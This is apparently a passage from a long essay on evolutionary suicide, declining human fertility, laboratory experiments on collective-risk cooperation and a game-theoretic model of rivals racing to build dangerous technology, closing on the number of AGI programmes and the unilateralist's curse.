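Malaria researchers have used the general idea to design a gene that would spread through the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* while reducing its numbers. *Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* lists 46 ways that releasing such mosquitoes in West Africa might do harm.

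### Fossils and extinctions in the wild

Some of the most suggestive evidence from nature comes from ostracods, tiny crustaceans whose shells fossilise well. The shape of a male's shell indicates how much he invested in reproduction. In *For the Good of the Species*, Peter Turchin, a researcher who argues that group selection shaped human societies, describes a 2018 study by Martins and colleagues of 93 ostracod species that lived in what is now Mississippi between 84 and 66 million years ago. He writes that the species whose males invested most were ten times as likely to go extinct as those whose males invested least.

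Turchin calls this a clear example of selection at several levels. The difference is large and is what we would expect if competition between males endangers a species, but it is a correlation. High male investment might go along with something else that made a species vulnerable. Even if the investment itself was the cause, it may only have left the species less able to cope with a change in its surroundings.

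Male Irish elk grew enormous antlers, presumably because males with bigger antlers won more fights and more mates. Turchin acknowledges that nobody really knows why the species died out, so we can't conclude that the antlers were the cause.

A fossil can show that a species disappeared and sometimes what it looked like beforehand, but rarely what its members would have gained by behaving differently. Parvinen and Dieckmann think evolutionary suicide might be fairly common among extinct species, but that it is difficult to tell. If competition has made a population small, a drought may kill the rest, and the drought will look like the cause. And if selfishness weakened a species until a competitor displaced it, as in the model by Rankin and colleagues, the fossils would show only that one species replaced another.

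People can also set off this process. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model in which a fishery removes a constant weight of fish each year. Fish that mature younger and smaller have an advantage because they are more likely to breed before they die. As the trait spreads, the population can collapse even though the catch hasn't changed. If real fisheries behave this way, a collapsing fish stock could have an evolutionary cause that catch records would not reveal.

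### What usually stops the process

If natural selection so readily favours destructive traits, it is surprising that so much is still alive. Part of the answer is that such traits are usually expensive for the individuals that have them. Rankin and colleagues' model of fighting over breeding sites shows how this limit works. An animal that puts a share z of its energy into fighting, in a population where the average share is Z, has fitness proportional to

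(z ÷ Z)^a × (1 − b × z)

The first part is what it gains by fighting more than others do, and a is the strength of the incentive. The second part is the personal cost of fighting, which depends on b. Fighting stops increasing when

z = a ÷ (b × (1 + a))

With a = 0.1 and b = 1, this gives the 9% mentioned earlier. If fighting has no downside for the individual, there is no such limit. The formula leaves out the damage to the population, which affects every member equally, so it is a matter of luck whether the species can survive that much fighting.

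Competition can also slow as a population shrinks. Kisdi notes that an arms race over body size may stop because a smaller population has less to compete over. Dieckmann and Ferrière find that differences between individuals can let a population persist for a while on the brink of extinction. Members that have evolved past the point where they can sustain themselves die or fail to breed first, which leaves more room for the rest. A lack of genetic variation can also slow evolution towards the brink, but new mutations will eventually supply that variation.

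Sometimes the victims evolve a defence. In one of the bacterial experiments, a single mutation turned a cheater into a new cooperative strain, called Phoenix. Live Science reports that Phoenix produced more survivors than either original strain. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes other experiments in which long exposure to cheaters led normal bacteria to evolve a cooperative strain that could suppress the cheaters, probably by producing an inhibitor. Parvinen and Dieckmann mention an animal example, in which females evolve resistance to male harassment that might otherwise have wiped out the population.

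Dividing a population into separate parts gives cooperators more chances to win. In *Adaptation to a new environment allows cooperators to purge cheaters stochastically*, Waite and Shou grew yeast that supplied essential nutrients alongside cheaters that used the nutrients but supplied none. The cheaters began with the advantage, but in a fraction of the cultures the cooperators adapted better to their new surroundings and quickly took over. Their success can matter beyond a single culture if they can spread into places where cheaters have died out.

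Separation can even make cooperators harder to exploit. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* describes tests of a *Myxococcus* cheater against cooperators descended from a strain it could exploit. The cheater could no longer exploit some of these descendants, even though they had evolved without meeting any cheaters and differed from their ancestor by fewer than 20 mutations.

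Natural selection can also reduce the migration that a population needs to survive. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model of many patches of habitat, in which local populations sometimes die out and migrants refill the empty patches. If travelling is dangerous, individuals that stay at home leave more descendants. Migration then becomes rarer until it falls below a critical rate and the whole population goes extinct.

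### When there is only one population

Most of these safeguards work only if some individuals survive, and many also take time. Suppose that every member of a species belongs to one connected population, and that a trait raises the chance of a single disaster that would kill them all. After the disaster, no resistant mutant would be left to multiply, and no neighbouring population could recolonise the empty habitat. If the population didn't decline before the disaster, competition wouldn't ease in time to prevent it. Because the disaster would kill everyone together, the most reckless individuals wouldn't die first and leave room for the others.

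Resistance could still evolve before the disaster if the dangerous trait did some immediate harm. Bacteria that suppress cheaters have an advantage because the cheaters are already reducing the number of spores those bacteria form. If the trait only adds to the chance of a future disaster, resisting it brings no such advantage.

Harm to a trait's carriers can stop the trait in time, because it acts in every generation, even without any warning of disaster. But the harm has to exceed the benefit to the carriers. Suppose digging a channel through the dike gained a family 5% more descendants. If the digging also reduced its descendants by 6%, natural selection would keep the dike intact. If it reduced them by only 2%, the channels would spread, however likely they were to drown the valley.

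## Do human beings actually compete for descendants?

Few people try to have as many descendants as they can. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that a man with that aim would probably do best to donate as much sperm as possible to sperm banks, and a woman to donate eggs. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, and a welfare state would keep any extra children alive.

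Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human desires evolved in surroundings that no longer exist. Our ancestors didn't need to want descendants in order to have them, because wanting sex and looking after the babies that followed was enough. Contraception now lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having babies.

Demographers measure the change by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime at current birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable in the long run. Visic's *Fertility Rate by Country, 2026* reports that 104 of 194 countries are below that rate in the UN projection for 2026, with national rates ranging from 0.76 in South Korea to 5.84 in Chad.

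Official national fertility rates are still falling. The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026). Japan's fell to a record low of 1.14 in 2025, News On Japan reported. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude in an August 2026 paper, described in *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, that the whole world probably fell below replacement this year. The UN figures can't confirm or refute this, because those for years after 2023 are projections.

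Governments have found it hard to reverse the trend. China subsidises childcare and taxes condoms, yet its birth rate in 2025 was the lowest since records began in 1949, according to AFP's *China's birth rate falls to lowest on record* (2026). AFP reports that the cost of raising children and worries about careers deter many young couples from having children. These couples may well want children, but they also want other things.

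### What people compete for

These figures are compatible with Alexander's view that human striving evolved to serve reproduction. He argued that people couldn't have evolved to pursue the survival of their genes knowingly, because nobody knew about genes until the twentieth century. Instead, natural selection gave people desires that usually helped their genes survive, though he accepted that in modern surroundings these desires often don't have that effect.

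This makes Alexander's view difficult to test. It fits both people with many children and people with few, and he thought most people would give the wrong answer if asked what their interests were. But if he is right, the things people strive for should at least have brought people more children in the past.

Wealth seems to pass this test. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites evidence that richer people had more children before the demographic transition (the change from large families to small ones). Today greater wealth goes with fewer children, at least among women, and so does more education. In a study that Bostrom cites, women with a university education had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. These are correlations, and some women may be richer or better educated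 because they had fewer children. Still, people want wealth even though it no longer goes with a large family.

Alexander also expected people to care about how they compare with others, because success in natural selection has always been relative. He thought they would resist anyone who tried to limit their striving or decide for them when they had enough. He argued that lives haven't evolved simply for survival, and observed that people often risk theirs, mostly over status, resources or mates. We would expect such risks if people care about rank, but the risks don't show how much people care about it for its own sake, because someone might take the same risks for the comforts that status brings.

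This difference affects whether people can restrain themselves. A farmer who wants a full barn can stop cutting channels through the dike once her barn is full. But if every farmer wants a fuller barn than the neighbours have, they can't all be satisfied, however large the harvest.

Either kind of farmer can endanger the valley without thinking about grandchildren. If each channel brought 5% more grain instead of 5% more descendants, and each family wanted as much grain as possible, the families would still have the same reason to cut channels, and the valley would still have a 37% chance of survival.

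People want more from life than grain, so they should be more careful than someone who wants only descendants. If 5% more grain would make a farmer's life only 1% better by her own standards, she should refuse any risk of death above about 1%. A farmer who wanted only descendants would accept a risk of up to 4.8% for a 5% gain. Fear can raise the limit again. If the first farmer sees a 10% chance that richer neighbours will kill her family unless she keeps up with them, she will accept almost a 10% risk of a flood to prevent it.

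Alexander similarly described the rivalry between nations as a competition for scarce resources. He also thought that small groups with special interests might promote the arms race at everyone else's expense, and ultimately their own. So competition can conflict with survival even if people are pursuing wealth, power and security rather than descendants.

### Will low fertility last?

Natural selection continues even if nobody is trying to have more descendants than others. If some people inherit a tendency to have more children, that tendency should become more common. This is one reason the ecologist Garrett Hardin distrusted voluntary limits on breeding.

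The heritability of fertility is the share of the variation in family size within a population that comes from genetic differences. Collins and Page report that it was close to zero before the demographic transition, presumably because selection had already removed most of the relevant genetic variation. Contraception and new ways of life then allowed other genetic differences to affect family size, such as differences in how much people want children. Most estimates for modern populations are between 0.2 and 0.4.

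One of the oldest estimates of the heritability of fertility comes from Fisher, who found in 1930 that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. The effect roughly halves with each generation, as a genetic effect should, and Fisher put the heritability at 0.4. Later researchers used twins to separate the effect of genes from that of a shared home. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, heritability rose from near zero to between 0.4 and 0.5 as families became smaller.

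Collins and Page put heritability into the United Nations' forecasting model. For countries that have completed the transition, they assume that in each five-year step

change in fertility = (h² ÷ g) × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, h² is heritability, g is the number of steps in a generation, and θ is the average number of children in a child's family, including that child. θ is larger than f because large families contain more of the children. If one woman has no children, another has one and a third has three, the average woman has 1.3 children, but the average child belongs to a family with 2.5 children.

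Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which θ is always f + 1. With their heritability of 0.3 and six steps per generation, fertility therefore rises by 0.05 every five years, or 0.3 children per woman each generation, apart from random fluctuations. By the end of the century this makes a large difference:

| Children per woman, 2095–2100 | UN method | With heritability |
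|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

World population in 2100 comes to 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and is still growing.

The formula predicts the same increase in fertility whether women have one child on average or five, which can't be right forever. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that it predicts a constant rise in developed countries, which has not happened over the past half century. The formula also leaves out any changes in how many children people want that are not inherited.

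Forecasts of a fertility recovery can be wrong. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement rates. Fertility in Europe and Japan has since fallen to record lows. The European Union's rate is now 0.23 below its 20-year high, while the later model would have added 0.2 over 20 years.

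This doesn't show that selection for larger families has stopped, since other changes may have outweighed it. Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of life could delay a recovery, but they reasonably reply that people in rich countries already have effective contraception and that women's employment there is close to men's. Families there that are still large have therefore stayed large despite both, and only a new kind of influence would make them smaller. But new kinds keep appearing, and in a model by Kolk and colleagues, which Collins and Page discuss, new lifestyles can keep fertility low if they appear rapidly.

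### High-fertility groups

A religious group can pass on a tendency to have large families through its customs as well as its genes. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman in a 1953 study that Bostrom cites. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, the economist Robin Hanson expects world population to fall, then rise again as insular groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews multiply. If such a group had 400,000 members and doubled every 22 years, it would pass 100 million in 176 years, provided that its birth rate held and its young people stayed.

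Arenberg and colleagues examine both conditions. In the simplest version of their model, each woman in a high-fertility group has F daughters, a fraction p of the daughters keep the group's habits, and nobody joins from outside. The group shrinks if

p × F < 1

The same paper also gives an example in which daughters can switch between high and low fertility in either direction. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters are also high-fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and 25% of those become high-fertility. The population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% a generation, even though the high-fertility group is above replacement and most of its daughters stay in it.

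The example is close to the borderline, since the population would grow if 82% stayed instead of 80%. But a group like the Hutterites of 1953, with about 4.5 daughters per woman, would grow even if three quarters of its daughters left. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson doubts whether such groups can sustain their growth when many of their young people leave, but at that birth rate only very large losses would stop it.

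A fall in the group's own birth rate is therefore the greater threat to its growth, and Arenberg and colleagues find such falls in almost every population they examine. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, women born more recently had fewer children by the age of 30. The same was true of all 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education and type of settlement. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. These are broad categories, though, and a small sect could avoid the decline without changing the average.

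Low fertility could eventually threaten human survival. In *Perpetually Declining Population?*, Jeff Kaufman discusses a projection in which annual births fall below 10 million within 300 to 600 years, leaving a population so small that a minor disaster might wipe it out. He expects evolution to raise fertility long before then. If he is right, competition for descendants would help save the species from this danger.

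### Descendants who want descendants

Bostrom suggests several ways human desires could adapt to modern conditions. People could evolve a strong aversion to birth control or a direct desire for descendants, or a culture that favours large families could become dominant faster than genes could change.

Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) argues that enough selection is likely to produce a direct desire for descendants. Selection favours creatures that act as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted more descendants than their rivals. Human beings do this through a jumble of habits and desires that worked well enough in the environments where they evolved. When environments vary and change, a creature that knows it wants descendants can work out how to get them, whereas an instinct against contraceptive pills would be useless against a new way of avoiding children.

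He thinks the argument holds for both biological and artificial descendants, and under any government that lets selection continue. If officials decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at pleasing the officials. The only way he sees to avoid this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he doesn't think the benefit would justify that.

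He later partly changed his mind. *More On Evolved Values* compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression and win allies. Future people's stated values might therefore stay closer to ours, even if their decisions increasingly helped them leave descendants.

Hanson gives no date, and even the rise of 0.3 children per generation in Collins and Page's model is slow compared with the spread of a new weapon. Selection could act much faster on minds that run on computers, which Bostrom thinks might copy themselves and double their numbers in days.

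Creatures who wanted descendants might not protect their species. Hanson leaves open how they would treat risks that fall on all their descendants at once. In every valley that survived, farmers who had ignored the danger of a flood would have more descendants than those who had refused to cut because of it. Selection would therefore favour creatures who wanted descendants but ignored the danger of losing them all at once.

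## Does concern about a shared catastrophe change what people do?

Most people say that human extinction would be bad and that society should try to prevent it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans surveyed called extinction bad. On average, respondents also thought that reducing the risk deserved funding more than areas of government such as education and health care.

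These answers don't show whether people care about the survival of the species or only about the people who would die. To find out, Schubert and colleagues used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst, but they can disagree about which difference is greater. Someone who counts deaths will pick the difference between the first two, while someone who cares most about humanity's future will pick the difference between the last two, because the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild.

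Without any prompting, only 23% of British participants and 19% of Americans thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse. Others answered after reading a different version of the story:

| Version of the story | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that humanity could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
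| The future will be long and far better than today | 77% | 67% |

(The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order. The effect of the sterilisation story on Americans was not statistically significant.)

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths from a catastrophe and neglect its long-term consequences. Most participants seemed to care about humanity's future when told how good it would be, but few thought of it unprompted.

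Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The median American thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk and guessed that it was spending 2%. A proportional share for a household earning $60,000 would be $6,600 a year, but the question didn't ask respondents to pay anything themselves.

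The priority people give to preventing extinction depends a lot on how researchers ask. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Coleman and colleagues also asked two samples to weigh extinction against other issues on the same seven-point scale. One sample gave slightly more weight to preventing extinction, and the other gave slightly less.

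These priorities were hard to shift by argument. The median American in the first survey said that extinction would need to be 30% likely this century to deserve top priority. In a later experiment, some participants first considered a risk to a single city of a million people. This cut the probability of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. Teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do didn't help either.

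### Alexander's prediction

Alexander thought that people would act against extinction only if they saw it as a threat to themselves and those they love and believed they could prevent it. He argued that people evolved not to dwell on their own deaths because thinking about something they cannot change does them no good, and he feared that they would put nuclear war out of their minds in the same way.

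Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of one sample of Americans believed humanity could reduce the risk of extinction. Another sample rated governments' power to reduce it at 5.8 out of 7 and a typical citizen's at 3.0. So a person might think the danger preventable and still see little point in acting themselves.

Surveys are a poor test of what people would do, because people give up nothing by answering. In a laboratory game, an experimenter can change how much each player stands to lose and how easily the players can prevent the loss, then see how much of their own money they give up. If Alexander is right, players should give more when they have more to lose and when their contributions are more likely to matter, and very little when only strangers would suffer.

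### A loss that falls on the whole group

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put players into groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, it paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

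If everyone paid a fair share of €20, or €2 a round, everyone went home with €20. If nobody paid anything, each player went home with an average of €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50%, and €36 when it was 10%. Players who cared only about money therefore had a strong collective reason to reach the target at a risk of 90%, and none at 10%.

Even at a 90% risk, only about half of the groups in the original experiment reached the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated the 90% version as a baseline, and most groups missed the target.

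Selfishness alone doesn't explain those failures. If the other five each pay €20, the sixth does best to pay €20 too, because she then keeps €20 for certain, whereas refusing leaves her a 10% chance of keeping €40. But if the other five pay nothing, she cannot reach the target alone and should keep her money. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if she expects the others to do the same. Players can also free ride, paying less and keeping more if they think the others will cover the shortfall.

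If a lack of assurance is part of the problem, talking should help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that groups in a similar game did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Talking made no difference to committed free riders, but it helped the more cooperative players keep giving after their group had fallen behind.

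### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know how much they must contribute to avoid a shared loss. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, everyone lost about €15. The students didn't know that the game represented climate change.

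In some groups the players knew they needed 150 chips. In others, a computerised spinning wheel set the number needed, from 100 to 200, after the players had bought their chips. The loss was either exactly €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and each pledged a number of chips, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

| What the players knew | Average target proposed | Chips pledged per player | Chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
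|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed and size of loss | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Chips needed only | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the number of chips needed was disastrous. Players who didn't know the number proposed higher targets than those who did and pledged at least as much, but at least three quarters of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Among players who knew the number, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged.

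The payoffs explain the difference. If a group knows that it needs 150 chips and has 149, the last chip saves each player €15 and costs at most €1. If the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200, each chip after the 100th reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the usual 5 cents, so she loses 80 cents on a €1 chip. But the same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. Players would each go home with €30 if they bought every chip, and with €16 on average if they bought none.

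This turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. (This applies only to the €1 chips, because a 10-cent chip is worth buying if the group already has 100.) The families in the valley face the same problem, since none can count on its own restraint to save the dike.

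Given this, Alexander's prediction needs to be more precise. Players in every version of the game faced a personal loss, and every group could have prevented it for certain by buying all 200 chips. But believing that "we" can prevent a disaster wasn't enough when no player could be sure her own contribution would make the difference.

Fear of a disaster still has some effect when nobody knows where the danger begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews later experiments of this kind and finds the same collapse, but it also finds that people cooperate more when there is an unknown danger point than when there is none. In Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, more than a third of players who didn't know the danger point bought all ten cheap chips and no others, though a purely selfish player was expected to buy none.

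Eighteen of Barrett and Dannenberg's 20 groups succeeded when they knew the target, compared with about half of the groups in the earlier game at a 90% risk. Better coordination may be one reason, because their players first exchanged proposals and pledges, which made 15 chips each an obvious share. But the costs, group sizes and number of rounds also differed, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to communication.

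### When only later players suffer

In those games, the people who failed to pay bore the loss. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) removed that personal threat in *Cooperating with the future*. In their game, each group can use up a resource or leave it for the next group, and later players can't reward or punish earlier ones. The Harvard Gazette (2014) describes groups of five online players dividing up 100 units.

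According to the economics site Evonomics, most players were willing to give something up for the next group, but perhaps only if they could expect others to do the same. When each player decided alone, free riders still took too much for the resource to last. Bownds (2014), a psychology blogger, quotes the finding that groups consistently sustained the resource when a binding vote set how much everyone took.

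*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which each generation of participants could pay for something that benefited only later generations. Generations seldom raised enough unless their members could punish each other, and punishment was only partly successful.

These results go against the strongest reading of Alexander's prediction, since many people did make sacrifices for strangers. They fit a weaker reading, that concern for strangers is usually too weak, or too unevenly shared, to protect a common resource. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of a personal stake more directly by giving some players a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves. This made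 them more cooperative, except when they also heard a recording of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suggest that the noise made players feel part of a large crowd, in which they and their descendants would be less likely to benefit.

People also care more about some strangers than others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants chose between a selfish option and one that left more for a later generation. The first, with 1,393 participants, used groups created for the experiment, and the second, with 1,781 participants from Japan and China, used nationality. In both, participants were more likely to sacrifice for a later generation of their own group and more likely to be selfish toward one from the other group.

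If this carries over to larger dangers, people will work harder to protect their own country's grandchildren than a rival's. A danger to the whole species threatens both, so even someone who cared only about her own country would have a reason to reduce it. But she would have less reason than someone who cared about everyone, and might prefer that the rival country do the work.

### When the worst groups are eliminated

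The largest rise in cooperation came from an experiment about a different kind of "extinction". In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016), 168 students at the University of Valencia played in groups of four. In each round, a player received 50 units of play money and chose how many to give to the group. Each unit given paid half a unit to each of the four members, so the giver lost half a unit while the group gained one. Each player earned 100 units a round if everybody gave everything, and 50 if nobody gave anything.

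The players played ten rounds under one of four sets of rules, then ten more. In the baseline, nothing happened between the two blocks. Under "group comparison", players knew they would learn after the first block whether their group was in the top two thirds by earnings. Under "group extinction", the bottom third of groups would also have to stop playing. Under "individual extinction", the third of players who had earned the least would have to stop, regardless of their group.

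| Rules | Given in rounds 1–10 | Given in rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35% | 25% |
| Group comparison | 42% | 35% |
| Individual extinction | 36% | 23% |
| Group extinction | 92% | 62% |

Rick Wilson, one of the researchers, said in *The threat of group extinction proves a powerful motivator* (2016) that people respond to threats to their group. They did in this experiment, but the threat was very different from the extinction of a species. A third of the groups would be eliminated however much everyone gave, so a group could save itself only by outdoing another group. Giving more therefore couldn't make everyone safer.

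Players gave almost everything when giving helped their own group to outlast its rivals. The other rules help to explain why. Learning how their group ranked had little effect by itself, so pride in beating other groups can't be the whole explanation. The threat of elimination wasn't enough on its own either. When individuals were eliminated rather than groups, generous players helped their neighbours to overtake them, much as an animal that shows restraint loses its place within its group.

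This supports Darwin's idea about rival tribes, but it gives no reason to expect the same sacrifice for humanity as a whole, which has no rival group to outlast.

The effect also wore off. The surviving groups knew that there would be no more eliminations, and their contributions fell from 85% to 28% of their money over the second ten rounds. By the last round, any difference between their contributions and those of the other players was small enough to be due to chance. Alexander thought that if only dread kept people from nuclear war, they would have to keep renewing it. Ten rounds of a game can't establish that, but they show how quickly cooperation can fade after a threat has passed.

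### From students to states

Nobody in these experiments could lose much. Barrett and Dannenberg gave every student an extra €20 so that nobody would lose their own money. In Eckel and colleagues' study, players earned €17 on average, and those who went "extinct" stayed at their computers and collected 50 units a round. We can't infer from these experiments how people would behave if they thought their children might die.

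Higher stakes needn't make people more careful, because the temptations may grow too. People's choices depend on how much they must give up to prevent a loss, compared with its size and probability. In the game with the €120 target, a fair share was half of a player's money, while in Barrett and Dannenberg's game a player could help to avert a €15 loss by spending €6. At a 10% risk of losing €40, a selfish player had no reason to pay €20. A 5% chance that everyone dies is a smaller probability of a much greater loss, and we can't learn how people would weigh it from experiments with small sums.

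Repeated play also makes the games unlike a real catastrophe. Players contribute over several rounds, so they can see what others are giving and adjust before it is too late, whereas states can hide some of what they do. Experimenters can also run another session after a group fails, which would be impossible after human extinction.

Another difficulty is that states differ from the students who played these games. A state's negotiators answer to voters, who may object if their country accepts a larger burden than others. Alexander thought that where a small group makes the decisions, those few people and their families have to feel the threat. States are also unequal, while the players in most of these games started with the same money. *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (2025) points out that people making real decisions about climate change face wars and pandemics at the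 same time. A study of one risk in isolation may therefore mislead.

The games about shared losses also didn't reward anyone for finishing ahead of the others. A student who spent €6 and avoided a €15 loss had done well, even if a free rider in the same group had done better. A state that cares about its rank might not consider that a good result. Alexander thought that fear of a common disaster would restrain rivals only if all of them expected to lose heavily and about equally. Otherwise, whoever expected to lose least might decide that the disaster would leave them ahead.

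## Why would rivals build a technology that could kill them too?

Alexander thought that arms races were almost as old as life, because teeth and claws are weapons too. Most slow down when they harm the individual too much, as when a predator becomes so fast that it lacks strength or bears too few young. Alexander argued that human arms races lack this limit. People have so reduced the threat from predators, hunger and disease that the main danger to any human group is now another human group.

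The closest parallel Alexander could find was runaway sexual selection, in which females prefer the males with the most extreme version of some trait, such as the peacock's tail. Even that trait stops growing once it becomes too great a burden on the male. Alexander thought an arms race has no such limit, because each new weapon makes going without a reply seem worse to the other side than building one. The weapons also use up resources, so the rivals compete harder for what remains and have more reason to arm. And because people measure success against their rivals, no fixed number of weapons satisfies them.

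He looked for arms races between animals that had ended in a way people could accept, and found none that had ended for good. One side may win locally, but then a new round begins. Stand-offs and alliances against a third party are also temporary, and only extinction ends a race permanently.

The comparison with peacocks leaves out foresight. A government that expected a weapon to kill its own people would seem to have reason enough not to build it.

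### Two rivals

Suppose two rivals can each build a dangerous technology. If neither builds it, each gets a payoff of 1. If only one does, the builder gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. If both build it, neither gains an advantage, so each gets 1. If they go extinct, each gets 0. Each builder adds an independent chance p of killing everyone, so both survive with probability 1 − p if one builds and (1 − p)² if both do.

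A rival that expects the other to hold back compares 1 with 1.5 × (1 − p), so it gains by building if p is below 1/3. A rival that expects the other to build compares 0.5 × (1 − p) with (1 − p)², so it gains by building if p is below 1/2. The expected payoffs to one side are:

| Risk per builder | Both hold back | Build alone | Hold back alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
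| 0.4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

At a risk of 0.1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side expects more from building than from holding back, whether the other side holds back (1.35 against 1) or builds (0.81 against 0.45). So both build, and each expects 0.81 with a 19% chance of extinction, although each would have had 1 if both had held back.

At 0.4 it is an assurance game. A side no longer gains by building alone, since 0.90 is less than 1, but a side that expects the other to build does slightly better by building too. At 0.6 each side should hold back even if the other builds.

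As with the channels through the dike, the technologies to worry about are the ones that might kill everyone but probably won't.

In the middle range, the trust a side needs depends heavily on the risk. At a risk of 0.4, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 37.5% likely to do the same. That threshold is about 80% at a risk of 0.35 and 14% at 0.45.

These results depend on how bad it is to fall behind. If defeat would be as bad as extinction, holding back alone is worth nothing, so a side that expects its rival to build should build too, at any risk short of certainty. The game then stays an assurance game however far the risk rises above 1/3.

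The problem gets worse if the rivals care only about who is ahead, which is Alexander's point about relative success taken to the limit. Extinction would then be a draw, worth 1 to each side like any other draw, and each side would build at a 99% risk whatever it expected the other to do. Few governments can be that indifferent to death, but a government that cares partly about rank will accept more risk than one that doesn't.

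### When rivals disagree about the danger

The game assumes that both sides know the risk, p. Suppose the true risk is 0.4 but one side believes it is 0.2. That side builds because building alone looks worth 1.2. The other side knows the true risk, but it now gets 0.36 if it builds and 0.30 if it doesn't, so it builds too. One side's mistake has started a race that both would have avoided if both had known the true risk.

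The more actors there are, the more likely such a mistake becomes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take some step that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each makes an independent error in judging the step. If the step is harmful and each of N members has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

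1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging the danger and building the technology, the chance that at least one builds it is about 40%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the mental work people do. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. If each of 72 actors had a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one would is over 97%. Most of the 72 probably couldn't have built anything so dangerous, but the risk rises with the number of actors who can.

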